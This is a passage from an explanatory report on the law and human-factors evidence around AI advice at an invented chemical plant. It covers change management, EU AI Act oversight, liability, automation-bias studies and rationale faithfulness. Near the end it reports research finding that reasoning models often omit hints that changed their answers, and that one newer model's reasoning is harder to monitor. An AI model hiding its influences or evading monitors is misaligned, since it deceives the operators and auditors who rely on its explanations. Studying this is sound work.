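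#### A staffing cut

A program recommends four operators on the night shift instead of five. The rule doesn't mention staffing, but *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo to OSHA's regional administrators, explains when it applies to staffing changes. A smaller crew may no longer be able to follow the existing procedures. If so, the employer has to use management of change, and the process has to remain safe in emergencies as well as in normal operation. At the invented plant, the review should therefore cover what the fifth operator does in an emergency.

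Fairfax treated budget cuts the same way. A large cut in maintenance spending could force a plant to test or replace equipment less often. That would change its maintenance procedures, so the cut would need a review. Cuts to corporate staff whose work doesn't involve operations or maintenance don't need one. By the same reasoning, when AI software recommends a later overhaul, for safety reasons or to save money, the plant needs a review if it has to change its inspection schedule to follow the advice.

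The purchase of a plant doesn't automatically require a review either, but changes in the value-creation plan might. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, sought a broader rule. In 2007, it asked OSHA to require a review of any merger, staffing change or budget cut that may affect process safety. By July 2013, the board had classed OSHA's response as unacceptable, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). Fairfax used much the same examples, but his memo did not extend the rule. An employer who believes that four operators can follow the old procedures can still conclude that no review is necessary, and the operators may be the only people who know that this is wrong.

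Local authorities can go further. *Management of Organizational Change* (2024), guidance from the Californian county agency Contra Costa Health, lists downsizing, acquisitions and new technology among the causes of organisational change at chemical plants. All three would apply if a company bought a plant and introduced AI to cut staff.

A review can also create a duty to act. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation, a formal finding that the employer broke the rule, if a review had addressed a known hazard but the employer had not taken the necessary safety actions in time. A manager therefore can't just file a warning about the reactor and leave the flow unchanged.

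The EU's counterpart is the Seveso III Directive, which requires operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents. Operators must include management of change in their safety management system. This duty applies whether or not AI suggested the change.

### When the EU AI Act treats the software as high-risk

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent assessment of the product. It also qualifies if Annex III of the Act lists its use, unless it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

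What the law requires of a plant optimiser depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the term excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation. But it includes any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An energy optimiser could therefore be included or excluded.

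The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compares two kinds of household heating software. Software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. Cooling water for a reactor that gives off heat is much closer to the gas appliance example.

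If the invented plant were in the EU, a vendor could still argue that the optimiser belongs to the plant rather than the reactor vessel. The vessel is pressure equipment, which the AI Act covers, but a whole factory usually isn't a product, and the EU's pressure equipment law doesn't apply to equipment that a user assembles on its own site. However, the European Commission says that an add-on or remote service can be high-risk even if the vendor sells it separately.

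The vendor might also argue that a separate safety system would stop the reactor before a bad setpoint hurt anyone. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but it leaves unclear how much other protection layers count. The draft covers software that influences a hazardous process as well as software that controls one, so running in advisory mode probably doesn't exempt the software by itself.

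It is less clear what counts as a failure. The Commission includes wrong outputs, drift and unstable performance. But an optimiser can calculate correctly and still recommend something unsafe because engineers didn't account for cooling-jacket deposits in its objective. A lawyer could call that a wrong output or a correct answer to a badly chosen problem.

Maintenance software may qualify more easily than an optimiser. The draft guidelines count detecting wear as a safety function when the worn part's failure could hurt people. They also let the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, define the system's purpose in manuals and sales material, so a provider has some reason to advertise lower repair costs instead of safer pumps. Advertising it that way doesn't exempt the software from the other test, which depends on what happens when the software fails.

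Annex III matters less to most factories. It includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, so an optimiser at a district heating plant could qualify. Employment is also on the list, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*. This covers software for decisions such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss. A tool that picks which of five operators should go is probably covered, but one that only proposes using four instead of five probably isn't. Tools that rank companies for a private equity firm are not on the list, even if the resulting purchase affects hundreds of workers.

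The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, according to a companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Companies that ignore the final version will need good reasons, since the authorities are likely to use it as their starting point.

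### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the article, the system has to make it possible to check the output, and a company can't comply just by writing a procedure that tells somebody to check it.

Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Stopping the system has to bring it to a safe state, so at the invented plant, an off switch that left the flow at 80 m³/h might not be enough. A better one would return the flow to 100 m³/h.

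The article sets no minimum time for a review. Oversight seems hard to call effective when recommendations arrive every 5 minutes and each takes 10 minutes to check, but no court has ruled on such a case. A provider could have the system make recommendations less often, or have people review the limits on the software's actions and let it act within them. Companies that use high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation may not have that authority.

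If a factory turns a general language model into a high-risk system, for example by having it decide when to shut down a reactor, the factory becomes the provider and the provider's duties pass to it. The original supplier normally has to help with information and technical access, but under the Omnibus it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The factory can check the supplier's terms for this before it builds the tool.

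#### Dates

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff in learning about AI, at any level of risk | 2 February 2025 (softened in July 2026) |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
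| AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Many optimisers are retrained on new data every week, and it is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant change.

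#### Machinery

The European Union's Omnibus treats machinery separately. The AI Act still determines whether an AI system in a machine is high-risk, but most of the Act's duties, including Article 14, no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it, which will be true if the Commission finishes on time.

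Until then, the Machinery Regulation has some rules of its own. From January 2027, for example, it requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions. An energy optimiser wouldn't normally be one of these. Pressure equipment stays fully under the AI Act, so at the invented plant, software for the reactor vessel and software for the pump beside it could fall under different laws.

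### Who is liable for the harm?

The company that runs the plant is the most likely to be liable. In the US, the process safety duties fall on the employer, and buying advice from a vendor doesn't transfer them. If the company changes the flow without a review that the rule requires, it breaks the rule even if the software was excellent. Neighbours can sue the company for injuries and damage. Its workers usually can't sue it for negligence, because US workers' compensation pays them without proof of fault in exchange for that right. An injured worker who wants more therefore has a reason to sue somebody else, such as the software vendor.

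The vendor's contract with the plant often limits what the vendor has to pay the plant, but it doesn't bind an injured worker or neighbour who never signed it. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to reasonably prove this, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once they have shown that it is likely. Companies can't claim for a ruined reactor under the Directive, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

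Directors are less exposed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, a chemical company's board should have some way to hear about dangerous temperatures. But such a claim belongs to the company, and shareholders bring it on the company's behalf. After a buyout, the main shareholder is often the private equity firm that picked the directors, and it may not want to sue them. If the accident bankrupts the company, a trustee acting for the creditors might sue instead.

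The private equity firm usually risks only its investment. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is directly liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant if it runs the plant itself, for instance through an employee who manages work there but has no post at the subsidiary. Owning the subsidiary, supervising its budget or setting general policies isn't enough. Under this test, a firm that asks through the board for a 25% lower energy bill would probably not be liable, but it might be if its own specialist tells the plant to run at 80 m³/h. The case concerned a law on cleaning up hazardous waste, and courts may use other tests for an explosion.

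This gives an owner a reason not to have its specialists examine the reactor closely. Closer examination makes them more likely to notice the danger, but it also makes the owner look more like the plant's operator. The owner can reduce this problem by paying for independent engineers who report to the plant's own managers.

#### When the software only gave advice

Courts have often treated information differently from physical products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A US appeals court ruled that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not liable under product liability law. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might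 be more like the charts. An optimiser that gives a precise instruction, such as "80 m³/h", resembles a chart, while an assistant that writes three paragraphs about possible causes of an alarm looks more like the encyclopedia.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new Directive covers software but still excludes pure information, so a vendor may argue that its recommendation is information that the software merely delivered. This argument seems weak for an optimiser, because the software's whole purpose is to produce the recommendation. It could be stronger for a tool that compares companies and suggests a 25% energy cut, since a deal team, a board and several engineers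 handle the suggestion before it affects a valve.

A vendor can also blame the person who accepted the advice. In the US, this defence depends partly on whether the vendor could have foreseen that an operator would accept it, and a vendor that advertises how often operators follow its software would struggle to deny foreseeing it. Under the EU Directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim, so a neighbour could claim in full from the vendor even if the operator should have rejected the proposal. If the operator is hurt, a court can reduce the compensation for the operator's own fault, so an operator who had five minutes to check the number could bear part of the loss.

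In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. National law still governs those claims, and outcomes may differ between EU countries. Vendors and plants can settle some of this in their contract by specifying who sets the limits, who validates each new version of the model, and who pays if the advice is wrong.

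## Do reviewers catch bad recommendations?

Reviewers catch many simple errors but often miss the ones that take specialist knowledge to see. Experts doing familiar work seem harder to mislead than people hired online for a study. How well a plant's operators would do is still unclear, because the AI gave only good advice in the experiment that most resembles a chemical plant.

### A control room with an AI suggestion box

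In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 people into four equal groups to work in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had software that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtering software and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI suggestion box.

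*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the box worked. A probabilistic model, based on physical equations and expert knowledge, checked for faults and could identify the cause before an alarm sounded. The box then listed only the steps of the procedure that applied at that moment. If a step required a number, such as a nitrogen flow, a reinforcement-learning agent proposed one. The box showed this number if it fell within the range the probabilistic model recommended, and otherwise showed only the range. The participant made every change by hand, so this was advisory mode.

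Each participant dealt with three faults in sessions of 15–18 minutes. The right-hand column compares the group that had the AI with the group that had everything except the AI:

| Fault | The participant's job | Significant differences with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails in the methanol tank | Adjust the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow backup and adjust the pump | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, settings closer to the written procedure, less serious consequences |
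| Cooling fails in the heat recovery section and sets off a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator can fix the fault | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI clearly helped with the two simpler faults. In the alarm flood, where people probably needed help most, it did not significantly affect whether the reactor overheated. Abbas and colleagues suggest this was partly because the agent could adjust the controls faster than a person could follow.

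Filtering the alarms, which doesn't require AI, did reduce failures in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). But the researchers ran about 30 statistical tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Abbas and colleagues also used eye trackers, smartwatches and questionnaires to compare 47 participants with and without the AI. Those with the AI reported a lower workload and looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. The paper is inconsistent about situational awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. According to the abstract, awareness rose with the AI, but in the detailed results it fell. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent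 on the system. Both papers come from the same project, so they aren't independent evidence. If awareness does fall, operators would have less knowledge of the plant to check the next recommendation against.

#### Was the AI ever wrong?

The researchers treated the AI's numbers as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error. Participants who departed further from the advice took longer to stabilise the plant. The experiment therefore measured how well people follow good advice, and it can't show whether they would have refused bad advice.

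Checking an AI's advice can look like a weakness when the advice is always good, because checking can then only slow people down. One study participant, who relied on the written procedures and thought it important to check the AI against them, reacted more slowly and had more alarms than another who relied on the AI.

To test whether people catch bad recommendations, the researchers would have had to make the box sometimes give bad advice, such as lowering the nitrogen flow while the tank was already losing pressure, and count how many people refused it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) published the project's data, so other researchers can study how people used the box, but they can't learn from it whether people would reject bad advice.

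### When the advice is wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people some wrong answers and attributed them to an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. The 2,784 participants, all in the US, did paid tasks on the website Prolific. Each looked at ten tables from company reports and judged an answer about each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote these answers to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong answers.

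The participants judged about two-thirds of the answers correctly. How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the AI's answer | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong answers and 55 on correct ones, so they don't seem to have slowed down when an answer was wrong.

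At the invented plant, a flow of 8 m³/h instead of 80 would be like the misspelt number, and most operators would probably notice it. But the faults that make a well-calculated recommendation unsafe are mostly like the broken rules. A flow of 80 m³/h looks normal on the screen, and only someone who knows about the scale in the cooling jacket could tell that it is a mistake.

#### The effort of saying no

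Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected an answer, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%), and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

A plant manager who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore miss the harm in making rejection harder, because wrongly accepting a proposal can do much more damage than wrongly rejecting one. If an operator at the invented plant can accept a proposal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the plant may save a few dollars on cooling but let through the one harmful proposal.

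Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no clear difference. A larger bonus might work better, but it wouldn't help people catch errors they don't understand.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways too. Still, it would be a mistake for a plant to choose its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers.

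### Experts and familiar tasks

People paid a few pounds to judge emissions tables have little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that such low stakes may explain much of why studies disagree about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online workers, or experts doing tasks outside their jobs. The bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, and all four studies that found no bias used experts in this way.

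This is encouraging for plants, where operators know the equipment and could be hurt by it. But thirteen studies are not many, and the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something from incomplete data, which is harder than checking a fact. An operator reviewing a recommended cooling flow also has to predict how hot the reactor will get.

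Experts sometimes give up a correct judgement after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were to the correct side and 38 were to the wrong side, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

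The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that misled an expert must be higher. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a reactor, a larger error could matter more than an additional one, since ten degrees over the limit is much more dangerous than one.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public both rejected an AI's correct advice significantly more often than they accepted its wrong advice. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched to a wrong answer in roughly 4–9% of cases, depending on the group.

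All the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Most plant software shows the recommendation first. An operator who sees "80 m³/h" at the top of the screen may never work out what flow they would have chosen.

### Consultants and a misleading business case

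In the best-known experiment on management advice, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers designed one task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Using the spreadsheet alone would tend to lead them to the wrong brand, and the interview notes contained the details needed to correct that mistake.

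In an experiment where consultants had to recommend a brand, about 84% of those without AI chose the right one, compared with 60–70% of those with GPT-4. A short training session on using the model didn't help. Graders rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations more highly, even though more of these recommendations were wrong. On a separate set of tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced much better work.

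GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models would probably solve this case. The experiment still shows what happened when capable people used a good tool on a problem it couldn't handle. Newer models fail on fewer problems, but the remaining failures may be harder for people to recognise. A reviewer who has seen a tool give a hundred good answers also has less reason to suspect the next one.

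The 25% energy cut planned for the invented plant could come from a similar mistake if the buyers trusted the cost comparison and ignored a retired operator's warning about it. A memo based on the comparison could be well written but wrong, and an investment committee that judged it by its writing would miss the error.

### When overriding makes things worse

People who have the power to reject advice can use it badly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a tool that helped decide what to stock. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

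This is strong evidence, because the merchants were professionals doing their normal jobs with real money. But the overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past data are a poorer guide. Likewise, operators at the chemical plant are most likely to know better than the software when conditions are new.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse.

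This is a serious objection to relying on human review. If an optimiser is better than the operators at choosing flows, the operators' changes will on average raise the energy bill, and may sometimes make the reactor hotter. Reviewers need to be good at telling which recommendations to reject, and much of the evidence suggests that they aren't. But these experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks where one mistake does about as much harm as another. At the car-parts retailer, stocking the wrong brake pads loses some sales, whether the tool or a merchant chose them, while a mistake at a reactor could be much worse.

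#### The arithmetic of a rare disaster

Suppose the invented plant's optimiser makes 10,000 recommendations a year that are large enough to matter. A good one saves $50, and operators wrongly reject one in ten of those. One in 100,000 is dangerous, and accepting it causes a $20 million accident. Operators catch half of the dangerous ones. The yearly value of letting them override the software is:

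N × (q × c × L − (1 − q) × r × g)

N is the number of recommendations a year, q the share that are dangerous, c the share of those that operators catch, L the loss from an accident, r the share of good recommendations that operators reject, and g the gain from a good one. With the invented numbers, each recommendation gives:

0.00001 × 0.5 × $20,000,000 − 0.99999 × 0.1 × $50 ≈ $100 − $5 = $95

Across 10,000 recommendations a year, the net gain is about $950,000, because the plant gives up $50,000 in savings but avoids an average of $1 million in accident losses. Operators would need to catch only one dangerous recommendation in 40 to make up for the lost savings.

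A dangerous recommendation arrives about once in ten years, so in nine years out of ten the accounts would show only the $50,000 loss from the overrides. A manager who ran a one-year trial would probably conclude that the operators were wasting money.

The result changes if a separate safety system prevents, say, 99 out of 100 of these accidents. The expected loss from accepting a dangerous recommendation then falls to $200,000, the benefit of overriding falls from $100 to $1 per recommendation, and the policy loses about $40,000 a year. Operators' ability to override is therefore most valuable against hazards that no other protection layer covers, including those the safety system's designers didn't foresee.

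The formula also assumes that overrides never cause accidents. An operator who rejects advice to increase the cooling could cause one, and a plant would have to subtract that risk. The plant could reduce it by asking operators to get a second opinion only before they set the cooling flow below what the software recommends.

### Experienced crews, production pressure and rare faults

The students in the formaldehyde experiment did not have years of experience with the plant or the AI. An operator who remembers what happened the last time the flow was low is much better placed to reject 80 m³/h. But the same operator may also have accepted thousands of good recommendations from the software, which could make a bad one easier to trust. Trust built over years is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three answers all right or all wrong and found no clear difference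 in how people judged the later ones, but three answers are far fewer than an operator would see over years of shifts.

Crews also work together. A colleague may question a change, or a supervisor may have seen the same fault at another plant. But each person may assume that somebody else has checked. Experiments on people working alone can't show which effect is stronger.

None of the participants had to defend rejecting a recommendation to a boss whose bonus depended on the energy bill. At the invented plant, an operator who refuses the lower flow puts a board-approved target at risk and may have to explain this every week. The time limit in the pathology experiment is a poor substitute for that pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Being accountable for accidents may lead operators to check recommendations more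 carefully, while being accountable for missed savings may lead them to check less.

Rare faults are the hardest to study. Four of the seven scored answers in the emissions experiment were wrong, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect errors. An operator who sees one dangerous recommendation in 100,000 has no such reminder. The experiments also mostly count cases where people followed wrong advice. They provide much less evidence about cases where software fails to give needed advice and nobody notices, which *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges as a limit of its design.

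A plant can't easily measure this from its own records either. Engineers would need roughly 100 dangerous recommendations to estimate the share that operators catch, give or take about ten percentage points. The hypothetical plant, which gets one every ten years, would take 1,000 years to collect them. Engineers could insert bad recommendations into a training simulator instead, but operators who know they are being tested are likely to check more carefully than they would on a real night shift.

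## Does asking for the rationale help?

A rationale helps when the reader can check it quickly and would notice a mistake in it. Otherwise, it mostly makes people more willing to accept the recommendation, right or wrong. Much depends on what the software provides when someone asks "why?", because "rationale" can mean very different things.

### A ranking, a cause or a paragraph

When asked for a rationale, many tools rank the inputs that influenced the prediction most. SHAP, a common method for this, takes the difference between the current prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

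A ranking can describe the model accurately without revealing the model's error. In the earlier case of hot and cool feed, the invented plant's model had learned from incomplete records that less cooling water makes the reactor cooler. Its average prediction is 90 °C, and it predicts 88 °C at the recommended flow of 40 m³/h, so SHAP would accurately report the flow's effect on the prediction as "cooling-water flow: −2 °C". But with hot feed, cutting the flow from its average of 50 m³/h to 40 makes the reactor 3 °C hotter. The ranking also gives no clue to the cause of the error, because it lists only the inputs the model received, and feed temperature wasn't one of them.

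A causal account describes the process instead of the model. In this case, the feed brings in heat and the water carries it away, so reducing the water flow would make the reactor hotter. Any operator would see that this contradicts the recommendation. A causal account can also be wrong, but engineers can test it because it predicts what turning the valve will do.

A language model can write a plausible causal explanation without doing any calculation. For example, it might write, "Slower water spends longer in the jacket and absorbs more heat, which keeps the reactor cooler." Each litre does absorb more heat, but fewer litres pass through, so the water removes less heat in total and the reactor gets hotter. A tired operator on a night shift could easily miss this error.

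Software can also combine a ranking with a language model's text. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, used SHAP to find the three inputs that contributed most to each prediction, then had GPT-4o turn them into short explanations. Such text reads like a reason, but only the ranking comes from the prediction model. At the invented plant, a language model might write that the low flow "helps keep the temperature down", which would repeat the same error.

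### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the recommendation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a faithful explanation matches the model's true reasoning process. The SHAP figure of −2 °C is faithful, although it is wrong about the reactor. The sentence about slow water is plausible, but it is neither faithful nor true.

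An unfaithful explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is good. Suppose an assistant recommends a new bearing for a pump because most past reports about that pump ended with a new bearing, but writes that the vibration readings show wear. Even if the bearing is worn, the engineer will now expect the assistant to detect wear from vibration readings, and may rely on it for a pump with no such history.

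Readers can't easily tell whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard maths and science problems from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Some people also saw the working that the model had written before answering, and others saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the original working.

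A plant optimiser's rationale is easier to check because engineers can rerun the calculation. "80 m³/h is the cheapest flow at which the model predicts 80 °C or less" is a faithful explanation. If a language model rewrites it as "80 m³/h balances safety and efficiency", the explanation loses the cost criterion and temperature limit that made it useful.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

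Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether this working mentions what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions, such as a user's opinion about the answer or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A long explanation isn't necessarily complete, since reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

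Hints like these come up at work. An engineer at the invented plant might ask an assistant, "The board wants 25% off the cooling bill. Can we run at 80 m³/h?" The question contains a target and the answer the engineer hopes for. If the assistant agrees and writes three paragraphs about heat transfer, nobody can tell from the text whether it would have recommended 80 m³/h if the engineer hadn't suggested it.

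Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hints that had changed their answers in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so a plant can't assume that a bigger model's explanations will be more faithful. The rates also depend on how researchers count a mention. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

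In a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who reads only the answer would miss most of these mentions. Palod and colleagues add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning rather than the original.

Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In tests on three small models, they took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the written reasoning had contributed to the original answer. They also had the models explain the same answer repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations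 mentioned it came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, generating more explanations hardly raised that chance.

This is a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to reduce the risk in a plant. An operator will read one explanation, not sixteen, and an incomplete one can leave out the fact that would have made the operator suspicious.

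Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. A model could also mislead people deliberately, and its rationale would then be part of the deception.

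### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions like those on US law school admission tests. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so following it blindly gained them little. Most groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some of these groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

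The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words behind its prediction. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

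Three experiments from 2026 measured right and wrong advice separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people assess used-car prices. Palod and colleagues gave each person eight exam problems, four of them with wrong answers, and chose people who knew the basics of the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used law-school logic questions. The figures show the change from no explanation to an explanation:

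| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Reasons in ordinary language | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Reasons by a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

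The last row is the most encouraging, since people got much better at both, possibly because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to find the mistake, while the price of a used car depends on facts outside the advert. That can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used logic questions and found no overall benefit. Even with the language model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

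Asking for arguments on both sides looks promising, but Palod and colleagues had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. The operator could still easily try it by asking for the best reason not to lower the flow.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some people separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Disagreement didn't change people's decisions. At the invented plant, an optimiser and an assistant might agree on 80 m³/h only because both use the same historian, and an operator could mistake this for independent confirmation.

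### The cost of checking

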